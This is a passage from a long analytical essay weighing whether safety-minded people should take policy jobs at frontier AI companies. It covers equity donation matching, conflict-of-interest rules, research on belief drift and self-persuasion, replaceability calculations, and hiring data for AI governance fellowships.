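Anthropic also matches equity that its employees pledge to charity. According to one employee writing online in 2025, relatively early staff could pledge up to half of their equity, and the company would add three shares for each one pledged. Later staff could pledge up to a quarter, and the company would match it one for one.

According to Canelakes, Anthropic's filings for its offering confirm both ratios, and about half of the staff take part. Anthropic's advertisement for a policy adviser also lists optional equity donation matching as a benefit, so the scheme isn't only for engineers. The scheme costs shareholders a good deal. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic had told prospective investors about a large non-cash expense for its giving.

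The early terms are much more generous than the later ones. If the adviser in the example has the later terms and pledges a quarter of the vested shares, worth $51,875 at the offer price, charities receive $103,750. If an early employee with an equal holding pledges half, worth $103,750, charities receive $415,000. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate of about $23 billion in staff pledges and about $53 billion in matching contributions from Anthropic. Those totals fit the matching ratios only if about two-thirds of the pledged stock is on the three-for-one terms. A safety-minded person who takes a policy job in 2027 hoping to give as much as early employees can will be disappointed.

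Little of this money has reached charities so far. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Even then, many may put them into donor-advised funds, which are accounts for charitable giving that have no deadline for paying anything out. An employee's pledge can be legally binding, as one Anthropic employee said theirs was, but the founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity is not. Anthropic's prospectus describes it as a "voluntary, revocable" expression of intent.

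Donation matching makes it harder for generous people to leave. Anyone who resigns early gives up shares, but if they planned to donate those shares, the charities also lose the company's contribution. How much good the donations would do compared with the work itself is a separate question.

### Contacts, knowledge and job security

80,000 Hours recommends AI companies for career capital mainly because employees learn how the technology and the industry work, meet influential people and add an impressive name to their CV. It thinks this matters most early in a career, when people's work has little effect and they have decades left to use what they learn.

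The policy job advertisements suggest that much of this depends on the role. Anthropic's policy adviser writes fact sheets, tests how different audiences respond to arguments and prepares for sudden news. These skills are useful, but a bank or a drug company would teach most of them. Anthropic calls deep expertise in AI policy a plus, not a requirement. The adviser also has to be happy serving the lobbying teams without having outside relationships of their own. Studies of American lobbying found that contacts earned a more reliable premium than expertise, and an adviser in this job would make few new contacts in Congress.

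For its external affairs associate job, OpenAI wants applicants who already have a network and credibility among civil rights and community groups, including groups that may distrust the company. The associate would meet many outsiders, but someone who had spent ten years at an advocacy group earning these groups' trust would bring career capital to OpenAI, and could lose some of it if former colleagues saw the move as changing sides.

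Inside knowledge is also valuable, but it becomes outdated quickly. Anthropic's adviser works on policy strategy for new models before they launch. A year after leaving, that person will still know how the company makes decisions, but competitors will have overtaken the models they saw. Confidentiality rules may also keep them from sharing the most interesting parts of what they know.

Company jobs aren't especially secure. OpenAI's reorganisations broke up the teams that Brundage and Achiam led. The alternatives can also be insecure. In early 2025 the Trump administration dismissed dozens of recently hired staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, despite government work's reputation for job security. Independent institutes often depend on grants that last a year or two, and many positions are fellowships of a few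 months.

A nonprofit can also lose its funding suddenly. The Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, supported a lot of work on AI risk. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. People with children or a mortgage may reasonably prefer a company job because of this risk, even if they would accept a lower salary to work at a nonprofit.

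### How a stake can close off later jobs

80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may worry about a candidate's history at an AI company, particularly if the candidate still has money in it. US criminal law bars executive branch officials from working on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, or those of a spouse or minor child.

Suppose the adviser from the example moves to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation with $207,500 of vested Anthropic shares. The adviser could not take part in testing an Anthropic model, and probably could not work on a rule for all frontier developers either, because it would affect a small and identifiable group of companies that includes Anthropic. Federal regulations exempt holdings of up to $15,000 for matters involving particular companies and up to $25,000 for more general ones. These exemptions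 cover only publicly traded securities, so they didn't apply to Anthropic shares before the offering.

Selling the shares removes the conflict, and officials who have to sell can often postpone the capital gains tax. Selling was difficult while Anthropic was private, and the lock-up still prevents it for most shares. Until they sell, officials have to stay out of the relevant work or get a waiver. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, received waivers for his technology investments in 2025, but a junior analyst can't count on getting one. Even if new officials own no shares, ethics rules generally bar them from matters involving a former employer for a year unless the agency authorises it.

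These rules matter a lot for the government work that safety-minded people most often want. An agency that hires someone from Anthropic for their understanding of frontier models may be unable to assign them to work involving Anthropic, one of the few companies that build such models. The criminal statute doesn't apply to congressional staff, so a move to a senator's office is easier. British civil servants must declare interests that could conflict with their work, and their department can tell them to sell those interests.

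Independent evaluators set their own conditions for now, although the FRONTIER Act would require them to show independence from the industry to get a licence. A past job at an AI company evidently doesn't rule someone out, since Cunningham went from OpenAI to METR and Brundage co-founded an auditing institute. Shares are the easier part of the problem to fix, and anyone who may later want to move to government or evaluation has good reason to sell theirs as soon as the lock-up allows.

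### Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny's model

Economists have studied the general version of the claim that talent is in the wrong place. In *The Allocation of Talent* (1991), Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny asked what happens to an economy when its most talented people earn most in work that isn't useful.

In their model, able people gain by organising the work of others, because this spreads their talent over a larger operation. In a simple version, someone of ability A hires an amount of labour H and produces A × H^b, where b is between 0 and 1. A higher b means the operation can grow further before extra workers stop being worth their wages. A more able person hires more people, so profit rises faster than ability, in proportion to A^(1/(1 − b)). Someone with twice the ability earns four times as much if b is one half, and eight times as much if b is two-thirds.

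The most talented people therefore go wherever operations can grow large, the market is big, and individuals keep much of what they produce. This work may not be the most useful. If they start businesses, other people copy their improvements and the economy grows. If they become rent seekers, who capture wealth that others have created, for example by winning favours from government, the economy grows more slowly. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny found that growth had been faster in countries where more students chose engineering and slower where more chose law. This is only a correlation, and fast growth may itself attract students to engineering.

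Some of the model fits AI policy. Lobbying is a standard example of rent seeking, the companies have the money, and people respond to pay even when they care about a mission. If a safety-minded person thinks they could do about as much good at a think tank as at a company, salary can easily decide which job they take. Someone who intends to donate the difference has an altruistic reason to want higher pay, and a matching scheme strengthens it. Carlsmith wrote that he would accept Anthropic's equity for the time being, partly so that he could donate, but also for security, his family and the freedom to fund his own projects. He wanted to manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably.

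The model's assumption that people simply choose the highest income clearly doesn't fit, because some people with these skills work at advocacy groups. The model also treats ability as a single quantity that is useful everywhere, but a brilliant campaign manager may be a poor judge of safety tests. And company policy salaries rise with talent much less steeply than the model's profits do, so the pull comes mostly from working for a rich employer rather than from being exceptionally talented. Anthropic's salary range for its adviser spans only $30,000, and a rise in the share price benefits good and bad lobbyists alike.

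Reach may be a better substitute for money in the model. People with a mission want their ability to affect as much as possible, so the most able would go where they expect their work to spread furthest, perhaps to the company whose rules govern a widely used AI system. That could be a good allocation, but it would be a bad one if they overestimated what a company would let them change. The model can't show which it is, because it assumes everyone can tell useful work from rent seeking, and people disagree about which of the two a policy job at Anthropic is.

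Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak (2005) modeled workers who care about their employer's purpose. In their model, these workers will work hard for less money if that purpose matches their own, which is how nonprofits can compete with richer employers. An AI company that offers both a safety mission and a higher salary takes away much of this advantage, so an advocacy group has to either pay more or persuade candidates that its mission is better.

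Economists have tested in other fields whether higher pay attracts the wrong people, as Amodei reportedly feared. Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi (2013) randomly varied the advertised salary for public sector jobs in Mexico. Higher pay attracted more able applicants, who were no less motivated by public service. Erika Deserranno's (2019) findings in Uganda were closer to Amodei's worry. Advertising a community health job as more lucrative discouraged people with strong concern for others from applying. AI policy work is more like the Mexican jobs, which were salaried government posts, so independent institutes could probably raise salaries without losing the committed applicants they have now.

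## Whether the job changes what people believe

Even if well-paid company jobs attract committed people, those people could change their minds once they start work. Suppose someone joins a policy team believing that officials need emergency powers over AI models, and three years later thinks such powers would do more harm than good. They may have learned something about how models fail and how governments behave, or they may just have spent three years with colleagues who all thought so. The difference matters for the misallocation argument, which is mostly about staff who hold back proposals they privately support. Staff who stop supporting those proposals are no longer holding them back, and may no longer see any reason to leave.

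### Telling selection, persuasion and drift apart

People who work at a frontier AI company tend to think better of it than safety advocates outside do. Selection could explain the whole difference, because companies hire people who already agree with them and people who disagree don't apply. 80,000 Hours tells applicants that most employees who praise a company's impact are being honest, but warns that they were selected for their belief in its decisions. Employees may also have been persuaded by good arguments that outsiders haven't heard. Or their beliefs may have drifted because of friendship, loyalty or money, in a way they wouldn't endorse if they could see the cause.

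Selection continues after hiring, as people leave. Suppose a company has 100 policy staff, half of whom support emergency powers. If 30 supporters and 10 opponents quit over three years, support among the remaining staff falls from 50% to 33%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

To separate selection from the job's effect on beliefs, a researcher could ask everyone who reaches a final interview the same questions about AI risk and regulation, before anyone gets an offer. The researcher could then repeat the questions every year with those who joined, those the company narrowly rejected and those who later quit. Differences in the first round of answers would be due to selection. If the groups started out alike and their answers later diverged, the job would be changing what people believe.

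That survey couldn't separate persuasion from drift, since both happen after hiring, but the content of the changes would help distinguish them. Good arguments should also convince informed outsiders who hear them, and should sometimes lead employees to views that are bad for business. They should change views most on subjects where employees know more, such as how reliable a safety test is, and least on questions like whether Congress should override state laws. With drift, someone who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI would gradually take up OpenAI's positions. To isolate the effect of money, the researcher could compare teammates who joined a year apart and own very different amounts of stock.

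No such survey of AI company staff appears to exist. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted were worried enough about drift to advise against working at these companies at all. 80,000 Hours itself thinks staff are unlikely to reverse their views completely, because the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks. But it thinks staff could come to take those risks less seriously.

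### Irving's "AI lab blinders"

Geoffrey Irving agreed in December 2023 to join the UK AI Security Institute, left Google DeepMind, and became the institute's chief scientist. He is a technical researcher who also advised officials on policy, so his experience is only indirect evidence about lobbyists. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he writes that when he left DeepMind he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, because he believed most of the safety work he wanted to do needed a company's models and scale. He now thinks there was far more room for independent research than he had realised, and attributes the mistake, "uncharitably", to his "AI lab blinders".

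He has a plausible explanation of how this happens. Some safety research is easiest to do inside a company, such as work that requires full-scale training or complete access to the internals of the newest models. People who do this research can easily come to see it as the research that matters. Irving also cites cultural preferences and "a dose of groupthink", and concludes that company safety teams explore a fairly narrow range of strategies, which may not be enough.

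In this account, the company's advantage was real, and the error was to treat the work it helped with as the most important. People can make that error without bad faith or greed. A policy researcher could make it by overrating internal safety rules because only an employee can write them, and so come to underrate legislation, which people outside the company can also work on.

Irving's current view may be biased too. If working at DeepMind led him to overrate company research, working at a government institute could have led him to overrate research outside companies. He also wrote the essay as he was leaving the institute to found an alignment research nonprofit, and he was encouraging readers to apply for his old job. He had worked in both places by then, which counts in favour of his later judgement. But he changed his mind about where useful research happens, and doesn't report that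 DeepMind made him less worried about AI or less keen on regulation. Those are the beliefs that matter most for company policy staff.

### Debaters who came to believe their side

The cleanest evidence on whether arguing for a position changes people's beliefs comes from debating tournaments, because the organisers assign sides at random, so debaters can't choose the side they already favour. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) reports field experiments at four international tournaments with 473 debaters from 58 countries. The debaters learned their motion and side, had 15 minutes to prepare, and then argued for about an hour. The topics included immigration, climate change and the regulation of big technology companies.

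The researchers questioned the debaters at the start of the tournament, after they had prepared, and after the debate. Some questions were about facts that would help one side or the other. Another asked how likely teams arguing for the motion were to win in the other rooms, which measured debaters' confidence in the case separately from confidence in their own speaking. Accurate answers could win a cash prize, so debaters had a reason to give their real opinion.

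Before they knew their sides, the two groups gave the same answers to the factual questions. After 15 minutes of preparation, they were about 7 percentage points apart on the facts and about 6 points apart on which side would win elsewhere. Hearing the other side for an hour didn't clearly narrow these gaps, which were then about 5 and 8 points, although the debaters had listened well enough to list more of their opponents' arguments than before. At the two online tournaments, the researchers repeated the factual questions on the second day, and the gap was still about 80% as large as it had been right after the debates.

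Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. Experienced debaters showed about half as much bias in their beliefs about the facts, but no less in their confidence. The experts who judged the online debates predicted the bias fairly well, so it evidently persists even though the debating community knows about it. It seems to arise partly because people collect more arguments for their own side and then forget to take that into account.

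A company lobbyist does much the same thing for a living. Someone at Anthropic who spends months arguing that any order to block a model should need a judge's approval will know the dangers of emergency powers well, and will have spent much less time on the dangers of delay. The effect in the tournaments was modest, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, which is about a fifth of the average in comparable laboratory studies. It was weaker still when debaters divided money between charities, one of which favoured one side of the motion. This suggests that advocacy changes people's view of the facts more readily than their values. But debaters get a new topic every round, while a lobbyist may argue the same position for years, and the experiments can't show whether the effect accumulates.

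Schwardmann and colleagues also found that debaters whose prior beliefs matched their assigned side got higher scores. A company therefore has a business reason to hire lobbyists who already believe in its positions. Such hiring and the drift in beliefs on the job probably reinforce each other.

### Sustainability, privacy and AI ethics staff

Corporate sustainability managers resemble safety-minded policy staff more closely, since many join a business hoping to change it. Christopher Wright, Daniel Nyberg and David Grant interviewed such managers and consultants for *"Hippies on the Third Floor"* (2012). They found that the same person could take on different identities in different settings. The "rational manager" defended environmental measures in terms of costs and profits, the "green change agent" promoted reform inside the company, and the "committed activist" spoke more freely about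 the climate. The interviewees also told career stories that tied these identities together.

So a person can routinely make the business case without coming to believe it. This makes drift hard to detect from the outside, because a policy employee's public statements, and even their remarks in meetings, may be a poor guide to what they think. The interviews don't rule out drift either. People like to think they have stayed true to themselves, and someone who tells a tidy career story could have changed without noticing.

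AI ethics staff at technology companies describe doing this translation on purpose. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023) draws on interviews with 21 people involved in AI ethics and four in machine learning more generally. One interviewee, called Kate in the paper, very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams. She told them she was there to help them make a better product, because everyone could support that. A former intern described having to prove that a harmful feature would cost the company more money than restraining it would, and he never saw anyone find evidence that strong.

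The tactic limits what staff can achieve. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics in industry or had done so within the previous three years. These workers made progress when they could present a concern as a product quality or legal compliance issue, and had much more trouble with anything else. A safety-minded policy employee could persuade executives that reliability testing is good for customers, but would struggle to find a commercial argument for letting the government switch off the product. After enough years of raising only the first kind of proposal, they might stop thinking about the second. Neither study measured whether that happens.

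Some people keep their beliefs but leave the company. Dave, another of Ali and colleagues' interviewees, had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He quit because he expected that he would be the one to discover a problem around a launch and would have to blow the whistle without protection. Anyone surveying the company after he left would have found one fewer critic and might have concluded that staff had changed their minds. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so frightened employees may be underrepresented.

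The best evidence of drift among people in policy jobs comes from the privacy field. For *Industry Unbound* (2021), Ari Waldman spent nearly four years on fieldwork that included interviews with technology company employees, surveys and observation of product design. Privacy professionals, lawyers and public policy staff expressed views to him that were far more varied than their companies' official positions, though rarely hostile to corporate interests. Those views seldom appeared in legal briefs or testimony to Congress.

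Waldman nonetheless argues that many employees took on their bosses' views, in companies that rewarded deference. He also argues that employees whose every assignment is about notifying users or securing data come to see privacy as a matter of notices and security, and can sincerely call themselves privacy advocates while they help the company collect more data. Critics have a very similar fear about AI safety staff. But Waldman studied people who already worked in the industry, so he had to infer how the job had changed them. Some may have had a narrow idea of privacy when they were hired.

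### The dispute over Carlsmith's equity

When Joe Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic, a reader asked why he felt comfortable taking shares. The reader thought anyone helping to design Claude's character should at least not stand to lose a fortune if they concluded that a model was unsafe to train or release. Many people own some AI stocks, but an employee has far more influence over the value of their own company than over that of other companies.

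An Anthropic employee who also holds equity replied that equity was a very small part of the problem. They had argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, and couldn't recall ever thinking about their shares while doing so. They thought many other things biased them, such as their friends, a stable and prestigious job, the fear of saying something wrong or hurting people's feelings, and the appeal of having inside information. They had considered irrevocably committing all their equity to charity, but mainly to show outsiders that at least one employee was free of the financial bias.

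Someone else objected that people can't see everything that influences them, so not noticing a bias is poor evidence of not having one. The employee accepted that outsiders had little reason to take their word for it. Good evidence from medicine supports the objection. Michael Steinman and colleagues (2001) surveyed medical residents about drug company promotions and found that 61% thought the promotions didn't influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought the same of other doctors. Many of the residents must have been wrong about either themselves or other doctors.

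Another commenter pointed out that AI risk is so hard to measure that people will rarely be able to tell whether a particular decision clearly endangers anyone. Even an honourable person could then find a respectable argument for the profitable choice. This seems to deserve more weight than whether anyone consciously thinks about their shares, because most company policy decisions are this ambiguous.

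The employee may well be right that colleagues matter more than money. Schwardmann and colleagues' debaters had no financial stake in the motions and still came to believe their side. But the shares could still do harm. Schwardmann and colleagues also review laboratory studies, including an experiment by Zhuoqiong Chen and Tobias Gesche in which advisers who earned a commission for recommending a particular investment were later 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. One commenter under Carlsmith's post sensibly concluded that Carlsmith should refuse the equity and also have an explicit plan for dealing with his colleagues' influence. The commenter thought AI pessimists needed such a plan too, since they also spend most of their time with people who agree with them.

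Carlsmith took the objection seriously. He distinguished between two effects equity can have, which are distorting a person's judgement and giving them a reason to want something other than what is best for the world. He didn't want either to affect his work, and agreed that refusing the shares would go a long way towards preventing that. He decided to accept them anyway, for now, and acknowledged that some of his reasons, such as helping his family, weren't altruistic.

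He planned to keep the question under review, discuss it with colleagues, friends and advisers, and sell or give up the equity if his role or the wider situation changed. The weakness of this plan is that he will later have to decide whether the shares have become a problem, and by then they may have affected his judgement.

He was also unsure what the general rule should be. Companies could pay safety staff entirely in cash while keeping their total pay the same, which would remove the conflict without making the work less attractive. If safety staff had to give up their shares for nothing in return, talented researchers who also care about money might prefer to work on making models more capable.

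### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

80,000 Hours advises employees to keep friends outside the company, so that they aren't talking only to people whose incomes depend on its success. The psychologist Theodore Newcomb's study of Bennington College in the 1930s gives this some support. Most students came from conservative families, but the college was liberal. In the 1936 presidential election, 62% of first-year students favoured the Republican candidate, compared with 15% of students in their last two years. The students who stayed conservative had often kept close ties to their families or to a few like-minded friends. These ties may have protected their views, or students with firm views may have been more likely to keep such ties. But an hour of opposing arguments had little effect on the debaters while they still had a side to defend, so a monthly dinner with old colleagues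 probably won't offset the influence of a full-time job.

Savings make it easier to quit. David Card, Raj Chetty and Andrea Weber (2007) found that Austrian workers who qualified for two months' severance pay when they lost their jobs took longer to find new ones, which suggests that even a small financial cushion lets people be choosier. But there is no obvious reason why savings would keep anyone's beliefs accurate, and being able to afford to quit doesn't help someone who no longer thinks they should.

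Written conditions for leaving are meant to deal with that problem. A new employee might write down that they will resign if the company lobbies against independent testing. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran (2006) reviewed 94 tests of "if-then" plans and found that the plans helped people considerably in achieving their goals, but those people generally still wanted to achieve them. An employee whose beliefs have drifted can decide that the old condition was naive, much as Anthropic's leaders decided about their written commitment to pause. Such conditions are also hard to write. Holden Karnofsky has said that if he ran an AI company, he couldn't name in advance a level of capability at which he would pause, because so much would depend on what pausing would achieve.

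Writing down one's *views* before taking the job has better support. In a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues, 94 people negotiated over a fictitious lawsuit. Those who read the evidence before learning their side disagreed much less about what a judge would award than those who learned their side first. A later replication found an effect about half as large. Carlsmith was glad he had published many of his core opinions before joining Anthropic, and planned to stay in touch with people who saw AI differently. He wouldn't promise never to move closer to his colleagues' views, since they might be right. With a dated record, he and his readers can at least see how far his views have moved and ask what convinced him.

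The evidence is most direct for giving up equity, because experiments like Chen and Gesche's show that paying people to favour something can change what they choose for themselves. But a commission on one recommendation is much simpler than shares in a company, and nobody has tested whether AI staff who refuse equity judge risks more accurately. Those staff would still have a salary to lose and a position to defend.

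Another safeguard, listing the weaknesses of your own case, has done well in experiments. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Babcock and George Loewenstein reported that negotiators who were warned about self-serving bias expected to find it in their opponents but didn't correct their own estimates. When other negotiators had to list the weaknesses of their own case, the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. A policy employee could make such a list for every position they have to defend in Congress and show it to someone who doesn't work for the company.

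## The opportunity cost of one person's choice

Someone can keep their own judgement in a company job and still have been more useful elsewhere. The opportunity cost of taking the job is the good they would have done in the best job they turned down. Brundage gave opportunity cost as one of his reasons for leaving OpenAI. The misallocation argument's last premise, that safety-minded policy staff would achieve more in independent work, is also about opportunity cost. A fair test of that premise has to count what other people would do, because somebody else usually takes the job that a person turns down.

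### A formula for the comparison

Suppose a safety-minded person has one offer from a frontier company's policy team and another from a think tank, and each employer has a next candidate it would hire instead. The net gain from taking the company job is:

(Vc − Rc) − (Vi − Ri) + K + D

- Vc is the good the person would do in the company job, and Rc is the good the next candidate would do there.
- Vi is the good the person would do in the independent job, and Ri is the good the next candidate would do there.
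- K is the difference in career capital, counted as the good it lets the person do later. It is negative if the company job closes more doors than it opens.
- D is the good done by any extra donations, including whatever an employer adds through donation matching.

A positive total favours the company job. The numbers below are invented, the units are arbitrary, and K and D are zero throughout.

| Case | Vc | Rc | Vi | Ri | Net gain |
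|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 4 | 9 | 7 | +4 |
| The think tank has no good second choice | 10 | 4 | 9 | 1 | −2 |
| Executives reject most of the person's proposals | 5 | 4 | 9 | 7 | −1 |
| The company work is harmful | −10 | −4 | 9 | 7 | −8 |

In the starting case, the person would do only slightly more good at the company than at the think tank. The company job is still the better choice by a wide margin, because the think tank's next candidate is nearly as good as they are, while the company's is much worse. The think tank job becomes the better choice if the think tank's next candidate would do only 1 unit of good, because the think tank would then lose 8 units when the person goes to the company. It is also the better choice if the think tank's next candidate is still good but the company's executives let the person achieve only half as much.

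Leicht and Hermle's premise compares only Vc with Vi, which can favor the wrong job. In the second case, the person would do more good at the company than at the think tank but should still join the think tank. If Vc were 8 at the starting point, the person would do more good at the think tank, but the company job would still be the better choice by 2.

The more tightly a company controls its policy positions, the less difference it makes whether its lobbyist worries about AI risk. Two competent lobbyists who have to defend the same position will probably get similar results, whatever they privately believe. Someone who writes internal safety rules usually has more discretion, so their beliefs can make a bigger difference.

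### When the company's work is harmful

In the last row of the table, the person would do 10 units of harm and the next candidate would do 4. As 80,000 Hours points out, a job offer is a reason to think you would do the work better than the next person, and if the work is harmful, that means doing more harm. This weakens the defense people sometimes give for taking a harmful job, that somebody else would do it anyway.

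The defence works better for someone who would do the job less harmfully. If Vc were −1 instead of −10, taking the company job would prevent 3 units of harm, for a net gain of +1. This is roughly what people hope for when they join a company to moderate it. But the company has to let them do so, and a lobbyist who argues its case badly will probably not keep the job for long.

Some people would refuse the job even if its net effect were positive. Most moral theories that don't judge actions only by their consequences forbid harming someone even if another person would otherwise have caused the same harm.

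### The case against relying on replaceability

80,000 Hours helped to popularise this kind of reasoning. Its example was a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations but saves fewer than 100 extra lives, because another surgeon would probably have taken the job. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it stood by the principle but apologised for sometimes oversimplifying it. It worried that it had discouraged people from working at high-impact nonprofits by making them think they would achieve little there.

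It objects that replaceability shows only that people make less difference than they appear to, without showing how much less. If the employer can't find anyone else at the same salary, the job would otherwise go unfilled. The best candidate may also be much better than the second best. More recently, 80,000 Hours has written that replaceability is "usually too hard to model" to be an important factor. It also thinks the high salaries and fast hiring at AI companies suggest that they are short of talent, so each recruit adds to the total work done. That is probably truer of engineers than of lobbyists, because a company can use almost any number of good engineers, but there are a limited number of congressional offices to lobby.

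The effect of taking a job also depends on what the next candidates would otherwise do. Suppose that, at the starting point in the table, the think tank's next candidate would otherwise do 5 units of good working for a senator, and the company's next candidate would otherwise do none lobbying for a bank. If the person joins the company, the think tank hires its next candidate and the senator's office loses 5 units, which turns the gain of 4 into a loss of 1. If the senator then hires someone who does 3 units of good, the result is a gain of 2, unless that hire leaves a gap elsewhere. These replacements continue until an employer recruits from outside the field or leaves a post empty, and nobody with a job offer can trace them that far.

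The formula also suits a job that a talented person can reshape much less well than one with a fixed description. Brundage's teams at OpenAI started its external red teaming, and without him the programme might not have existed, so it makes little sense to ask how well the next candidate would have run it. Similarly, there was no next candidate to co-found his auditing institute.

People can agree on all the facts about a job and still disagree about its value. 80,000 Hours would give a high Vc to someone who writes good internal safety rules, while Leicht and Hermle might give the same person a negative one.

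The value of independent work also changes with politics. Britain hosted an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023, but at the Paris summit in the same series in early 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he wasn't there to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone argues in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that independent advocates can still do useful work in such periods. They can raise political interest, look for proposals that genuinely serve other goals such as growth or national security, or prepare plans for when interest returns. A blueprint for regulation could be of almost no use for three years and then very valuable in the week after a serious accident. Whittlestone works at a think tank, so she has a stake in this view, but her argument is a good reason not to judge an independent job by what governments want this year.

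The formula also works for only one person at a time. If a large group joined companies together, many of the people who would have replaced them would be in the group too.

80,000 Hours recommends paying more attention to career capital, the importance of the organisation's work and how well the job suits the person. It also suggests asking an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire the candidate. Someone with two offers can ask both employers. If a think tank says it would leave the post empty, the candidate has a much better estimate of Ri than they could make alone.

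### How many people could take each job

Few people work in AI governance. In September 2025 the equivalent of about 500 people worked full time on non-technical AI safety, which includes policy, governance and advocacy, up from about 100 in 2022. Around 600 more did technical research. These estimates are rough and rely partly on guesses about how many of an organisation's staff work on AI risk. They miss many academics and Chinese groups, and include people at broad AI ethics institutes who do little work on severe risks. They assume ten governance staff each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and leave out Anthropic's. The estimate for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation was also ten, so losing one person there would matter much more than losing one of 500 suggests.

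Many more people want to work in the field than there are places for. In 2025 GovAI received 18,000 applications for its three-month fellowships and took 81 fellows, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). That is about 222 applications per place, down from about 270 the year before, because GovAI added places faster than applications grew. A later job advertisement, GovAI's *DC Chief of Staff*, gives the number of applicants as nearly 20,000.

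This doesn't mean that 200 equally good people are waiting for every job, because fellowships are training programmes, and many applicants will be unsuitable or will apply to several programmes at once. Even among serious candidates, the gap between the best and the second best shrinks slowly as more people apply. If ability follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 candidates is on average about half a standard deviation ahead of the second best, and the best of 200 is still about a third of a standard deviation ahead.

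Employers report too many applicants for some jobs and too few for others. One AI safety organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects job, and one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready to do the work. Other posts stay empty for months, partly because some organisations would rather wait than hire the wrong person. While a post is empty, nobody does any good in it, so Ri is zero.

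Experienced people seem to be the hardest to find. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, spoke to hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. Their main difficulty was finding people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 advertised jobs at eight AI safety organisations on June 17. About 46% had a senior title, and only 6%, or roughly four jobs, were open to people early in their careers. An advertised senior job isn't necessarily hard to fill, but these figures fit what the hiring managers told BlueDot.

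Much of the best evidence of shortages concerns technical staff and doesn't show that a lawyer or a legislative aide would be hard to replace. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on the subject, found a strong supply of young technical researchers but too few senior ones to mentor them. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office can hire only EU citizens, is under pressure to balance 27 nationalities, and has a very small pool of European AI experts to choose from. In the United States, fewer than 1% of people who finish a PhD in AI go into government, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

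*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found that training routes were less robust for policy staff than for technical researchers. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* (2026) lists policy engagement professionals, who work directly with officials and legislators, among the people the field most wants. GovAI started the track that year to recruit people who had done this work in other fields. Since GovAI receives thousands of applications from would-be researchers, this recruitment suggests that someone who can get a bill amended is harder to replace than someone who can write a report about it.

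Rc is harder to estimate, because the companies don't say who came second for a policy job. Even the number of people who work on safety there is uncertain. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) thought they might all fit on one transatlantic flight, but that was a rough estimate, not a count of policy staff. For lobbying jobs, a company can recruit from across Washington at a high salary, so its next candidate is likely to be skilled. That candidate is less likely to be safety-minded, which matters only if the job leaves room for their own views.

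### Where people go after fellowships

Fellowships supply many of the next candidates for junior jobs. Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go* analyses 647 alumni of nine programmes and finds that about 80% still work in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Clay calls this only a rough indication. He worked quickly, used AI tools and his own judgement to classify jobs, and included only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, which people who left the field may be less likely to do. A third of the alumni came from MATS, a mainly technical programme, so the 80% isn't a good estimate for policy people.

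GovAI has a more useful figure for them: about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. The rest are mostly in graduate school, temporary jobs or other fields, including technical AI safety. The two percentages don't show that technical fellows are more likely to stay, because Clay counted anyone working in AI safety, while GovAI counted only longer-term jobs in governance.

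The Horizon Fellowship, which places experts in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, had an even better record when Founders Pledge assessed it. Horizon had placed more than 50 people, and everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. However, Founders Pledge was recommending Horizon to donors, and it warned that it was too early to be confident about the fellows' careers.

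Relatively few alumni seem to work at frontier companies outside the safety teams: roughly 30 people, or about 4.5%, in Clay's sample. They could include both policy staff and people who make models more capable, but nobody has published a breakdown. GovAI says its 2025 fellows went to Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as the UK AI Security Institute and several think tanks. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* lists a similar mix of employers for 129 alumni of another programme. So independent employers and companies recruit from some of the same programmes.

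People also move between independent work and company jobs. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* describes a fellow who went from ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, to GovAI and then to AI governance work at Microsoft. That is one person's career, but it shows that starting in independent work doesn't rule out a company job later. Someone who turns down a company job at 24 may be giving up less career capital than they think. Moving from a company to government can be harder because of company shares and conflict of interest rules.

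Other fellows struggle to find a permanent job. About 11% of Clay's sample and 20% of ERA's alumni went on to a second fellowship, which may be good training but can also mean that nobody has offered them a permanent job. None of these figures measures how many people would have entered the field without a fellowship, or how much good the fellows did once they were in it.

### Three people with different alternatives

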